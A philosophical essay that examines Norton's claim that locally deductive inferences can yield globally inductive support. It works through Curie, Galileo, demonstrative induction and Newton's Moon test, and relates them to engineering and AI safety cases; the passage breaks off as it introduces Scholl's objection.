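# Whether nearly deductive inferences can jointly support an inductive conclusion in safety arguments

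## The question and the ideas it needs

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and AI developers have adopted the idea for their models. Some people who design these arguments want every step to be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Yet nobody regards the finished argument as a proof, because its conclusion goes beyond the evidence: the system could still be unsafe despite the results of tests and inspections.

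John D. Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, makes a claim about science in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024) that seems to fit the same situation. He holds that inferences that are each deductive, or very nearly so, can support one another and together yield an inductive conclusion, one that goes beyond the evidence.

At first sight, deductive steps seem unable to add up to a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The conclusion of a deduction is at most equivalent to its premises, and usually weaker. Even after a hundred deductions, the final conclusion contains nothing that wasn't already in the original premises.

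Part of the answer is that the premises of an argument need not be the same as the evidence for its conclusion. Suppose that some evidence E and a further fact W together entail a conclusion C. Then C may go well beyond E, because W supplies the rest, but it can never go beyond E and W together. The harder question is what justifies accepting W, and most of the difficulties with Norton's claim, and with its use in safety arguments, arise from that question.

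### Deductive, inductive and nearly deductive steps

A deductive step is an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one of the premises. For example, if a bakery closes every Sunday and today is Sunday, then the bakery is closed today.

An inductive step is an inference whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, someone might infer that a bakery will be shut next Sunday because it was shut on each of the last ten Sundays. The premise could be true and the conclusion false if the owner has just decided to try opening on Sundays.

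A nearly deductive step would be deductive without a small qualification. For example, the bakery *generally* closes on Sundays, and today is Sunday, so it is closed today. This step is inductive, since today may be an exception. Such steps have their own name because the gap is small and easy to locate. Removing "generally" would make this one deductive.

In the opening chapter of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton calls an inference inductive if its conclusion is logically stronger than its premises. This is broader than generalising from samples, the meaning many people learned, and the difference causes confusion. Safety engineers use the word about as broadly as Norton does. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), the computer scientist John Rushby counts a step as inductive when the lower claims together "strongly suggest" the higher one, and as deductive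 when they imply it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe an inductive argument as one that aims only to show that its conclusion is probable or credible. "We have dealt with the four dangers we know of, so the machine is safe" is inductive in this sense, although it involves no sampling.

### Norton's material theory of induction

Philosophers have long hoped for rules of induction that, like the rules of deduction, work by their form alone and on any subject. The simplest candidate lets us infer that all As are B from the fact that some As are B. Norton tests it on Marie Curie's work with radium chloride. In 1903 Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram, and on that basis she stated, without restriction, that its crystals look like those of barium chloride. Other scientists rightly accepted the generalisation at once. But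 the same samples were also in Paris and weighed less than half a gram. The rule doesn't distinguish these facts from the one about crystals, so it would equally allow the conclusion that all radium chloride is in Paris. Banning properties that mention places would block that conclusion, but it would also block a good inference from the known kangaroos to the conclusion that all kangaroos are indigenous to Australia.

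In Norton's view, Curie's inference was good because a century of research on crystals had established which of their properties carry over from one sample of a substance to the next, not because it followed a rule. He generalises this point in his material theory of induction, according to which there are no universal rules of induction. Facts about the subject matter license each inductive inference, and since these facts differ from subject to subject, all induction is local. A fact that licenses an inference is called a *warranting fact*.

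Norton argues for the theory independently of the Curie example. An inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so any rule of induction would lead systematically to false conclusions in some possible circumstances. Whether we are in such circumstances is a question of fact. Norton's most ordinary example is a loose cable in a laboratory. A loose cable helped to mislead the physicists who reported in 2011 that they had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light.

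Another of Norton's examples is the inference from "past winters have been snowy" to the conclusion that future winters will be snowy too. This inference is reasonable in a stable climate but bad in a warming one. Norton says that adding the stable climate as a premise does not make the inference deductive, because a stable climate still allows the occasional mild winter. Although some warranting facts guarantee the conclusion given the evidence, others, like this one, only strengthen the support for it.

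The theory requires warranting facts to be true. Someone who relies on a false one commits the inductive counterpart of a logical fallacy, even if they sincerely believed it. Warranting facts are ordinary facts about the world, so they need evidence too, and the inferences from that evidence need warranting facts of their own. This looks like a regress. At a symposium in 2008, John Worrall and Tom Kelly suggested that the theory still faced the old problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying induction without relying on it. Norton concedes in the preface to the 2024 book that they were right and that he had not worked out his early reply in enough detail.

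In the book, which is the longer reply, Norton rejects the picture of science as a tower, in which particular observations support modest generalisations and these support grander ones. He prefers an arch, whose two sides hold each other up. Norton (2025), a short précis published under the book's title, gives an example. Archaeologists use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they use radiocarbon dating to check the dates they took from historical records. In this relation of *mutual support*, each body of results supplies warranting facts for inferences to the other.

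On Norton's account, scientists use hypotheses as masons use temporary scaffolding to hold up a half-built arch. They suppose a fact for which they have no evidence yet, draw the inferences it would warrant, and take on what he calls an *inductive debt*, the duty to find independent support for the supposition later. Some never find that support. The steady-state cosmologists of the mid-twentieth century supposed that the universe looks the same on the large scale at all times and in all places, which requires new matter to appear continually as the universe expands. They found no independent evidence for the supposition, and the discovery of the cosmic background radiation in 1965 strongly supported the rival big bang theory.

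Norton noticed that many of the inferences he had collected as examples of induction were deductions, or close to it, once the warranting fact was included as a premise. He describes the resulting support as "locally deductive but globally inductive". He uses entanglement to answer the puzzle about deductive content. When several propositions support each other deductively, a person who accepts all of them accepts something logically stronger than the evidence. One of his examples is Newton's argument that ordinary gravity holds the Moon in its orbit, where the evidence plus either of two hypotheses yields the other. Norton thinks such structures are safer than those made of inductive steps, since the individual steps add no risk.

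This answer shows how a set of propositions linked by deductions can go beyond the evidence, but a pair of wild guesses can do that too. Norton needs the evidence to *support* the whole set, and it is not obvious that deriving each member from the others and the evidence is enough to show that it does.

### What a safety case is

The British nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The definition quoted in that paper requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for its intended use and surroundings. Other industries followed, partly out of dissatisfaction with the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that a safety case has to be about outcomes. The developer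 must explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just show that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes into service.

Critics of the method think it creates false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

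Interest in safety cases for advanced AI systems has grown since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests at release, whereas in the older industries the argument begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Their objection is about the content of the argument, which has the same basic shape in both traditions.

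An invented example shows that shape. A carmaker wants to fit a new electronic braking controller. Its engineers draw up a list of hazards, the ways in which the controller could lead to harm, and they find three. The controller might fail to brake when the driver presses the pedal. It might brake when nobody has pressed it. Or it might brake harder on one side than on the other and pull the car out of its lane. They then set out their argument:

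- The *top claim*, the final conclusion, is that the controller is safe enough for this car on public roads.
- Under it stand three *subclaims*, one for each hazard, to the effect that the engineers have dealt with it.
- Under each subclaim stands *evidence*: track tests and the inspection of a backup circuit for the failure to brake, trials with faulty pedal signals for the unprompted braking, and measurements of the force at each wheel for the uneven braking.

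Rushby calls a step from evidence to a claim an *evidential step*, and calls a step from claims to a further claim a *reasoning step*. The evidential steps here are inductive, because ten thousand successful stops on a dry track do not guarantee a successful stop on an icy hill.

The reasoning step, from the three subclaims to the top claim, looks more like a deduction but isn't yet one. All three subclaims could be true and the controller could still be dangerous, for example, if a neighbouring component overheats it and nobody put that hazard on the list. To make the step deductive, the engineers have to add two premises: that the list contains every hazard, and that a controller is safe enough once its makers have dealt with every hazard. Adding these premises doesn't make the car safer or tell the engineers anything new about it, but it moves the doubt from the step to the first premise,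 where a reviewer can point to it and ask how the engineers searched for hazards. If they can only say that their search method *generally* finds every hazard, the step is nearly deductive.

Norton would call the two added premises warranting facts. Writers on safety cases have independently arrived at much the same idea. Barrett and colleagues attach a "warrant clause" to a step whose subclaims would not otherwise imply the claim above them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) treats every supporting link in an assurance argument as carrying an implicit warrant, and makes it explicit by specifying how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and how far to believe it if the premise is false. A deductive step is then the limiting case in which the conclusion is believed completely if the premise is true.

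### From science to safety cases

Norton's thesis is about science, so extending it to safety cases needs a separate justification, and the braking controller already gives some reason for caution. Rushby describes the argument in a safety case as a hierarchy, with evidence at the bottom and the top claim above. This is the tower that Norton rejects as a picture of science. His solution to the puzzle relied on propositions that support each other. The braking argument has none, since nobody reasons from the safety of the controller back to the results of the wheel measurements. Its conclusion does go beyond the evidence, but the evidential steps and the two warranting facts are enough to explain why, without an arch of mutually supporting propositions.

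The two kinds of argument also differ in purpose. Norton treats support as a relation between propositions that holds or fails regardless of what anyone believes. A safety case serves people who have to make a decision and cannot look up whether their warranting facts are true. Rushby says explicitly that truth is out of reach here and that the aim has to be justified confidence. Scientists can leave an inductive debt outstanding for decades, but a carmaker has a launch date, and any debt still outstanding then becomes a risk to people on the road.

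At least three questions are involved, and they are easy to confuse. The first, a question of logic, is whether deductions that depend on one another can give a conclusion real support beyond the evidence, or whether they only unpack what somebody assumed. The second is how much doubt reaches the top claim, since warranting facts are seldom certain and a long argument needs many of them. The third, a question about engineering practice, is whether real safety cases, including those for AI systems, have deductive reasoning steps at all, and whether the claims in them ever support each other as those in Norton's scientific examples do. An answer to one does not settle the others. Norton may be right about Newton even if no safety case resembles Newton's argument. And every step in the carmaker's reasoning may be a valid deduction while the top claim deserves little confidence because nobody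 searched properly for a fourth hazard.

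## Nearly deductive inferences and where their risk lies

Marie Curie had only a tiny quantity of radium chloride and drew a conclusion about all of it. The samples alone didn't guarantee that conclusion. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), finds the missing warranting fact in a result of nineteenth-century research on crystals, Haüy's Principle, which takes its name from an early proponent, René Just Haüy. With the principle added as a premise, the inference reads:

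- This sample of radium chloride is monoclinic (one of the families into which crystallographers sort crystals).
- Each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystal form.
- Therefore, all samples of radium chloride are monoclinic.

This is a deduction, and it needs only one sample. More samples would help Curie catch measurement errors, but they would not strengthen the logic.

The principle as stated is false, because some substances crystallise in more than one form, as calcium carbonate does in calcite and aragonite. Norton therefore weakens it by adding "generally". The weakened principle is true and makes the inference nearly deductive, but it doesn't entail Curie's conclusion, because radium chloride might be one of the exceptions.

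A chemist can keep the true premise and still have a deduction by also weakening the conclusion to "unless one of the exceptions intervenes, all samples of radium chloride are monoclinic". But chemists want the unqualified conclusion that all samples are monoclinic. Norton points out that it is natural to drop the "unless" clause, and whoever drops it takes an *inductive risk*, the chance that a conclusion is false although the evidence for it is true. He finds the same pattern in reasoning with probabilities. A scientist can deduce from some starting probabilities that a hypothesis is 99 per cent probable, but she goes beyond the deduction if she then accepts the hypothesis.

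The risk in Curie's case was small. Norton adds that it was even smaller if she tacitly meant only crystals prepared under conditions like those in her laboratory.

Norton distinguishes two ways an inductive inference can fail. If radium chloride had been one of the rare exceptions, Curie would have lost a reasonable bet. If most substances crystallised in several forms, the bet would have been unreasonable from the start. With the strict principle as a premise, she cannot lose a reasonable bet, because if the conclusion is false, the principle must be false too.

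### Galileo's law of fall

Galileo's inference about falling bodies contains no "generally", and the deduction takes more work. In *Two New Sciences* (1638) he describes slowing a ball's fall by rolling it down a grooved ramp. Historians cannot be sure that he did exactly this, though Stillman Drake identified a manuscript that seems to record such measurements. The distances the ball covers in successive equal times are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. These numbers alone don't settle how the series continues. The next two could be 9 and 11, if the series is the odd numbers, or 11 and 13, if it is 1 followed by the odd primes.

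Norton finds the warranting fact in Galileo's remark that the ratios are the same for "any equal intervals of time whatever". Galileo had no standard unit of time, so in each experiment he could only divide the duration into equal parts. He assumed that his results did not depend on how long the parts were.

This rules out the primes. Suppose we double the unit of time, so that each new distance is the sum of two old ones. The odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 become 4, 12, 20, which are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The primes 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 become 4, 12, 24, and the ratio changes to 1 to 3 to 6.

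In *Invariance of Galileo's Law of Fall under a Change of the Unit* (2014), Norton proves that the same condition rules out nearly everything else. A simplified version of the argument uses only whole numbers. Let g(n) be the total distance fallen after n units of time, with the distance fallen in the first unit counted as 1. Now switch to a unit that is m times as long. After n of the new units the body has fallen g(mn), and in the first of them it fell g(m). The ratio between these distances has to be what it was with the old unit, namely g(n). So

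g(mn) = g(m) × g(n).

The observed ratio of 1 to 3 gives g(2) = 1 + 3 = 4. The equation then gives g(4) = 16 and g(8) = 64, but finding g(3) requires one more premise, that the total distance keeps growing with time. Since 3⁵ = 243 is less than 2⁸ = 256, g(243) must be less than g(256). By the equation, g(3)⁵ is then less than 4⁸, so g(3) is below 9.19. Since 3¹² is slightly more than 2¹⁹, g(3)¹² must be more than 4¹⁹, so g(3) is above 8.98. Higher powers narrow the interval as far as we like, and 9 is the only number that always stays inside it.

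The same squeeze argument works for every whole number, so the only functions that meet both conditions have the form g(n) = nᵖ for some fixed positive p. Since 2ᵖ = 4, p is 2. The totals are therefore 1, 4, 9, 16, and the increments 1, 3, 5, 7, and so on. If the body had fallen seven times as far in the second unit as in the first, p would have been 3. Norton's proof also covers fractional changes of unit. It assumes that the body has a definite speed during at least one moment, instead of assuming steady growth.

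Galileo could not have given the general proof, which needs later mathematics, but he could have tried a few rival sequences and found that they failed. A correspondent, Baliani, reported that Galileo used the independence from the unit as a "probable reason" for his rule. In 1646 Christiaan Huygens proved part of the result, but he considered only distances that grow by a constant difference or by a constant factor. So Galileo's own inference was presumably inductive, and Norton has since found a set of facts that would have made it deductive.

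Those facts go well beyond what Galileo measured. He tried a limited number of time intervals, but the premise covers every interval, and it is false for bodies falling through air. For example, air resistance might limit a skydiver's speed to 55 metres per second. With a unit of one second, the distances fallen in the first two units are in a ratio of about 1 to 2.9, which is close to Galileo's. With a unit of ten seconds, the ratio is about 1 to 1.6. Someone who had timed only the first few seconds would have little reason to expect that change.

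The deduction also needs the ratio to be exactly 3, and no measurement shows that. If the second distance is between 2.9 and 3.1 times the first, p can be anywhere from about 1.96 to 2.04. Norton remarks that Galileo would naturally have considered only whole-number powers, and with that restriction a rough measurement is enough. But the restriction is another premise that the data don't establish, as is the assumption that a ball on a ramp is a fair stand-in for a body in free fall.

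### Demonstrative induction

Philosophers call these arguments *demonstrative inductions*. They are "demonstrative" because they are deductions, and "inductions" in the older sense of moving from particular cases to a general law. The logician W. E. Johnson gave this example in 1922: every specimen of argon has the same atomic weight, this specimen has an atomic weight of 39.9, and therefore every specimen has an atomic weight of 39.9.

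Dorling (1973), in *Demonstrative Induction*, sets out the general form. It has three premises:

- An existence premise: some law of a given form holds in all cases, though one number in it is still unknown.
- A uniqueness premise: in any one case, only one value of that number can be right.
- An instance: in this particular case, the value is k.

Some value holds in all cases, including this one (the existence premise), and that value must be k (the uniqueness premise), so k holds in all cases. Galileo's argument fits this pattern once we know that distance grows as some power of time, because a single ratio then determines the power.

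Dorling argues that physicists have reasoned this way far more often than philosophers have noticed. In 1831 the astronomer John Herschel recommended assuming a law general enough to cover an unlimited variety of particular laws, then letting the known cases narrow it down. In 1773 Henry Cavendish had used a single experiment to establish that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance, with an uncertainty of 0.02 in the exponent.

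Dorling finds such an argument interesting only if its extra premises do not imply the general law on their own and scientists could have been more confident in those premises beforehand than in the law. He finds Cavendish's argument uninteresting because Cavendish had to assume that the force followed some power of the distance, which was hardly more secure than the law he derived. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb did better in 1785. He measured the force between one pair of charged wooden balls at three distances and inferred, by ordinary induction, how the force between them varied at all distances. He already believed that one law governs all charged bodies, and with that premise the law for the two balls entails the law for all other charged bodies.

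Norton added to this literature in 1993 with a study of the discovery that energy comes in discrete amounts. In 1900 Max Planck had found a formula for how the energy of heat radiation is distributed over its frequencies. Physicists first showed that they could deduce the formula by assuming discrete energies. Henri Poincaré and Paul Ehrenfest then reversed the deduction. They started from Planck's formula and some background facts and deduced that energy must be discontinuous.

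The deduction from discrete energies to Planck's formula is typical of *hypothetico-deductive* testing, in which a scientist deduces some evidence from a hypothesis, checks whether the evidence is true, and, if it is, counts it in favour of the hypothesis. The deduction runs from the hypothesis to the evidence, so getting back to the hypothesis still takes an inductive step. Other hypotheses may entail the same evidence. For example, the odd numbers and the odd primes with 1 in front both entail that Galileo's series begins 1, 3, 5, 7. *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2014) gives a more serious example. Copernicus's astronomy entails the observed motions of the planets, but so does his astronomy combined with his Neoplatonic beliefs about the sun, and the method gives no reason to credit one more than the other.

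A demonstrative induction deduces the hypothesis from the evidence and the warranting facts, so it excludes every rival compatible with those facts. If the hypothesis were false, the evidence or one of the warranting facts would also have to be false. A demonstrative induction therefore shows far more than a successful prediction does, but it is much harder to obtain.

A scientist can use both methods on the same data. Galileo's deduction needs only the ratio of 1 to 3, so he could have predicted the 5 and the 7. If he had correctly measured a 6 instead of the 5, the ratios could not have been independent of the unit of time. The 5 and the 7 therefore test the deduction's premise.

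### The objection that risk only moves

If the extra premises go beyond the data, it isn't clear what a scientist gains by turning an inductive inference into a deduction. Dorling had already conceded that demonstrative induction does little or nothing to justify induction in general, since it "merely shifts the burden" onto the general premises. Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, develops this point into an objection, arguing that inductive risk can lie in the premises or in the rules of inference but can't be avoided.

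Logicians can build a deductive system with many axioms and few rules, or with no axioms and many rules, and prove the same things in both. They choose between the two for convenience. According to Magnus, the same holds for inductive inference. One chemist might follow a rule that lets her infer the crystal form of a whole substance from the form of one sample. Another might have no such rule but accept Haüy's strict principle as a premise and use only deduction. They would reach the same conclusions about crystals and be wrong about the same substances.

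Magnus adds that we can turn any inductive argument into a deduction by adding the premise "if the evidence is true, then the conclusion is true". Conversely, a deduction from an uncertain premise becomes an inductive argument if we start from the evidence for that premise. Galileo's inductive step came before his deduction, when he generalized from some trials to every possible unit of time.

Magnus is right, because inductive risk depends on how likely the conclusion is to be false when the evidence is true, and adding an intermediate premise doesn't change that. The added premise can even give us more to be wrong about. Calcium carbonate refutes Haüy's strict principle, which covers every crystalline substance, without showing that Curie was wrong about radium chloride.

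Michela Massimi, another philosopher of science, makes a more modest claim for demonstrative induction. She holds that its advantage is to confine the risk to particular premises, whereas an inductive method spreads it through the whole inference. Magnus replies that this may be good advice, like the advice to lift with your legs, but that the amount of risk is the same. In a nearly deductive inference, most of the risk lies in the warranting fact, and the word "generally" leaves a little in the step to the conclusion.

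### What a stated premise is good for

The natural reply is that people can examine a premise once it is stated. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that scientists can assess and control inductive risk by investigating the facts on which their inferences depend. He compares two inferences of the same form, one concluding that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do, and the other that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. A chemist who has to write down the missing premise will notice the difference. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

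Magnus is not convinced by this kind of reply, because a chemist could just as well examine the rule "infer from one sample of a substance to all of it" and restrict it to elements. The reply works only if scientists judge premises better than they judge rules, and Magnus knows of no evidence that they do. Any such difference would have to hold for most scientists and persist when their methods change.

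Still, the reply partly succeeds, because further evidence does change the risk, and people who know what they are assuming know what evidence to look for. Chemists who rely on Haüy's Principle can study other crystals, and Galileo could try other units of time. They could do the same with a carefully stated rule, so this benefit comes from stating the assumption rather than from the deductive form. The deductive form does add a test of completeness, since a premise must be missing if the conclusion could be false while every listed premise is true. This test is one attraction of natural language deductivism, the policy of writing ordinary arguments as deductions with their missing assumptions stated as premises.

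Some added premises are easier to check than others. The makers of the braking controller could make their argument valid by adding "if the track tests went well, the controller is safe", but a reviewer could hardly investigate that premise without investigating the controller's safety all over again. The premise "the list contains every hazard" is more useful because the reviewer can compare the list with the accident records of similar cars.

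People also cannot examine an assumption that nobody has noticed. In 1827 André-Marie Ampère published a formula for the force between two short pieces of current-carrying wire, which he claimed to have deduced from experience alone. Dorling reconstructs the argument as a deduction from four experiments and some further assumptions that Ampère stated openly, such as that the force acts along the line between the two pieces. Physicists now reject the formula. Dorling says we can understand the mistake only by taking account of the relativity of simultaneity, Einstein's discovery that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events happen at the same time. Ampère's readers took the same view of simultaneity for granted as he did, so they had no reason to ask for a premise about it, and a check for missing premises would not have helped them.

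This qualifies Norton's claim that structures made of deductive steps are safer because the steps add no risk. The claim holds if the warranting facts are as well established in deductive structures as in inductive ones. But a deductive step often needs a stronger fact than an inductive step, and stronger facts are harder to establish. Curie, for example, could have made her inference deductive only by relying on a false principle. And when two hypotheses support each other, as in Norton's main examples, the warranting fact for each is the other hypothesis, which is itself in doubt.

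## Two hypotheses each derived from the other

In his chapter on Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, Norton sets out the general pattern of two hypotheses that serve as warranting facts for each other. If E is the observed evidence and A and B are the hypotheses, the pattern has three parts:

- E and A together entail B.
- E and B together entail A.
- Overall, E inductively supports "A and B".

The two entailments are ordinary deductive steps, with A and B swapped as premise and conclusion. The overall inference from E to A and B together is inductive, since E could be true while A and B are false. In Norton's arch analogy, E is the ground, and A and B are the two sides, each standing on E and leaning on the other.

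Norton finds two such pairs in Newton's *Principia* (1687). Both involve an inverse-square law, under which a force drops to a quarter of its strength at twice the distance and to a ninth at three times. In each pair, B is the hypothesis that the force obeys this law.

### The Moon test

According to an ancient tradition, bodies in the heavens and bodies on Earth obey different physics. Newton argued against this by comparing the Moon with a falling stone. He had already argued that an inverse-square force holds the moons of Jupiter, the planets and our Moon in their orbits. He now wanted to show that the force on our Moon is ordinary gravity, the force that makes stones fall (hypothesis A).

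The Moon is constantly falling. If no force acted on it, it would move off in a straight line, and its actual path bends away from that line towards the Earth. Newton calculated that it falls 15.0934 Paris feet in one minute. (The Paris foot was a French unit of about 32.5 centimetres, so the distance is about 4.9 metres.) He then worked out what the same force would do to a body at the Earth's surface:

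1. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the surface is. If the force follows an inverse-square law all the way down, it is 60² = 3,600 times as strong at the surface.
2. A body there would therefore fall 3,600 times as far in a minute, which is about 54,300 Paris feet.
3. Nobody can watch a stone fall for a minute, so Newton converted the result to one second. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, and a second is a sixtieth of a minute, so he divided by 3,600 again.

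The two factors cancel, and the answer is 15.0934 Paris feet in one second. Pendulum experiments had shown that bodies on Earth fall about that far in their first second.

This shows that two accelerations are equal, but there might still be two forces. Norton points out that gravity might act only on earthly matter and the celestial force only on celestial matter. Newton excluded this with a general rule of reasoning, that we should assign the same cause to the same effect. Norton is uncomfortable with such rules and replaces this one with the fact that terrestrial and lunar matter respond to the same forces, so a piece of the Moon brought to the Earth's surface would fall like any other stone.

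Given that premise, the celestial force also acts on stones, and by itself it would make them fall 15 Paris feet in the first second. If gravity were an additional force of the same strength, stones would fall twice as far (Newton said twice as fast). They don't, so the two are the same force. E, the inverse-square hypothesis and the premise about matter therefore together entail that gravity holds the Moon in its orbit.

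Now suppose we start from A instead, and treat the falling stone and the falling Moon as effects of one force. The premise about matter lets us compare their accelerations directly. The stone's acceleration is 3,600 times the Moon's, and the stone is 60 times closer to the Earth's centre. Since 3,600 is 60², the force has grown as an inverse-square law requires. So E, A and the same premise about matter entail B.

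This reverse deduction uses only two distances, so it doesn't establish how the force behaves between the Moon and the Earth's surface. It is valid because Norton words B as a claim about how much stronger the force is at the surface than at the Moon. To derive a law for every distance, a physicist would need another premise, such as that the force varies inversely with some fixed power p of the distance. Then 60ᵖ = 3,600, so p must be 2. Cavendish needed the same kind of premise for electric charges.

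### Ellipses and the inverse-square law

In Norton's other example, A is the hypothesis that each planet moves along its own particular ellipse, with the Sun at one focus (one of two special points inside the curve). The evidence is a finite list of observed positions, and Johannes Kepler had found that ellipses fit them. B is the hypothesis that the Sun attracts the planets with an inverse-square force.

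Newton proved that if a body moves on an ellipse under a force directed towards a focus, the force obeys an inverse-square law. The direction of the force matters because a force proportional to distance, like the pull of an ideal spring, also produces ellipses, but it is directed towards the middle of the ellipse. In *Matter and Motion*, the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell used Newton's theorem to infer the inverse-square law from the planets' ellipses.

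Newton did not make that inference in the *Principia*, because he knew that the planets follow ellipses only approximately. Instead, he derived the inverse-square law from other phenomena and deduced from it that the planets would move in ellipses if the Sun were at rest and they did not attract each other. But the planets do attract each other, and Newton remarked that Jupiter disturbs Saturn enough to puzzle astronomers whenever the two are closest.

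This deduction still needs the observed positions as a premise. An inverse-square force also allows parabolas and hyperbolas, open curves on which a body passes the Sun and never returns. The planets return, which rules out the open curves, and their positions at known times determine which ellipse each follows.

For the inference to B, Newton had a better method than Maxwell's. It uses the aphelion, the point at which a planet is farthest from the Sun. Suppose the force varies as 1/r²⁺ᵟ, where r is the distance and δ is the departure from an exact inverse square. Newton showed that a planet on a nearly circular orbit travels from one aphelion to the next while turning through an angle of

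360° / √(1 − δ).

If δ is 0, the angle is exactly 360° and the aphelion stays in the same place. The ideal spring corresponds to δ = −3, which gives 180°. This is correct because an ellipse with the centre of force in the middle has two points farthest from that centre.

For δ = 0.01, the angle is about 361.8°. The Earth's aphelion would move forward by 1.8° every year and reach the opposite side of the Sun after about a century. Because the drift adds up, astronomers can detect tiny departures from an inverse-square law. If they could exclude a drift of even one degree in a hundred orbits, δ would have to lie within about 0.00006 of zero.

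Apart from the small effects of other planets, the aphelia do not move, and Newton concluded from this that the inverse-square law holds "with great accuracy". His argument tolerates small errors, because a small uncertainty in the aphelia's drift leads to a small uncertainty in δ. Maxwell's deduction, however, is straightforward only if the ellipses are exact.

Norton treats Newton's argument as a version of Maxwell's because Newton infers the law from a property of the ellipses. But the property he uses, a fixed aphelion, is much weaker than A and closer to the observations. Newton's own reasoning can therefore be read as a tower, in which astronomers observe fixed aphelia, the aphelia establish the law, and the law and the observed positions together establish the ellipses. He does not have to assume the ellipses to derive the law.

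The Moon test has a similar gap. Norton says Newton did not explicitly give the deduction from A to B, though Norton finds it natural. Newton later recalled that in 1666 he had compared the two forces and found them to "answer pretty nearly", and Norton thinks this agreement would also have given him confidence in the inverse-square law. In both examples, Norton has supplied part of the reasoning himself. This weakens the historical evidence that scientists rely on such pairs, though it does not invalidate the deductions.

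### What the evidence entails

If E and A together entail B, then E alone entails "if A, then B". Likewise, if E and B together entail A, then E alone entails "if B, then A". The two deductions therefore establish only "A if and only if B", which means that the hypotheses are either both true or both false.

For the Moon test, if we count the premise about matter as part of E, the four possible combinations are these:

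| Gravity is the force on the Moon (A) | The force follows the inverse square down to the surface (B) | Consistent with E? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes |
| True | False | No: the force at the surface would not be 3,600 times the force at the Moon |
| False | True | No: two forces would act on a stone, and it would fall farther than it does |
| False | False | Yes |

The last row describes a strange world, but a consistent example is possible. The force on the Moon could vary as 1/r instead of 1/r². At the Earth's surface it would then be only 60 times as strong as at the Moon, and it would pull a stone down by about a quarter of a Paris foot in the first second. A separate terrestrial force, which dies out long before it reaches the Moon, could supply the other 14.84 feet. A and B would then both be false, even though lunar and terrestrial matter would respond to the same forces, stones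 would fall as they do, and the Moon would move as it does.

Neither deduction excludes this world, so anyone who accepts "A and B" on the basis of E takes an inductive step. Given E, each hypothesis implies the other, so accepting both is no riskier than accepting either one alone.

The pattern doesn't guarantee that E gives any support to the pair. Suppose a conjurer seals two cards in envelopes and truthfully announces that they have the same colour. Given the announcement, we can deduce "the right card is red" from "the left card is red" and vice versa, so both deductions Norton asks for are available. But the announcement gives us no reason to think that both cards are red rather than both black.

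The Moon test differs in that its pair of hypotheses could have failed. If the Moon had fallen 20 Paris feet in a minute, a single inverse-square force would have made stones fall 20 feet in a second, but they fall only 15. In the strange world with two forces, it is a coincidence that the terrestrial force supplies exactly the missing 14.84 feet. This seems to be a reason to prefer one force to two, though how much it should raise the probability of the pair has to be calculated.

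However, this reason is hypothetico-deductive, since it runs from the hypotheses to the observation. The deductions in Norton's arches run the other way, as he insists, but they establish only "A if and only if B". The most natural argument that A and B are both true relies on the hypothetico-deductive support he wanted to replace.

In the planetary example, physicists now believe "neither A nor B", if we read the two hypotheses strictly. Norton notes that the planets follow ellipses that slowly turn. Mercury's ellipse turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the attraction of the other planets can explain. Newton's formula would need a δ of about 0.00000016 to account for this. Einstein's general theory of relativity explains the motion in a different way, and in that theory the inverse-square law is only an approximation.

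Both hypotheses are still well supported as approximations. Norton says the same of superseded theories generally, as long as we apply them within the domains that supplied their evidence. But an argument about approximations needs deductions that still work when the premises are slightly wrong, and proving "A if and only if B" for the exact versions doesn't provide such deductions.

Another of Norton's examples, from atomic physics, shows the inductive part more clearly. Hydrogen gas emits light at certain frequencies, which physicists sort into series. In 1908 Walther Ritz used the principle that every frequency is the difference between two terms on a single list. In suitable units, the two lowest frequencies in the Balmer series are 0.1389 and 0.1875. Their difference, 0.0486, is the lowest frequency in the Paschen series.

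We can deduce the entire Paschen series by subtracting 0.1389 from each of the other Balmer frequencies, and we can recover those Balmer frequencies by adding 0.1389 back to each Paschen frequency. Each series has infinitely many lines, of which physicists have observed only finitely many. Norton concludes that the observed lines and Ritz's principle inductively support the whole system.

The inductive risk concerns the lines that nobody has observed. If the pattern of terms changed after the hundredth, the Balmer and Paschen series would both depart from their expected frequencies at the corresponding lines. We could still deduce each actual series from the other by the same subtraction. The deductions therefore guarantee that the series agree, but not that the familiar pattern continues.

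### Scholl's objection and Norton's reply

Raphael Scholl, a historian and philosopher of the life sciences at the University of Pittsburgh, raised the problem in a commentary on Norton's book. Norton describes and answers Scholl's concerns in *Reply by the Author*, which *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026.

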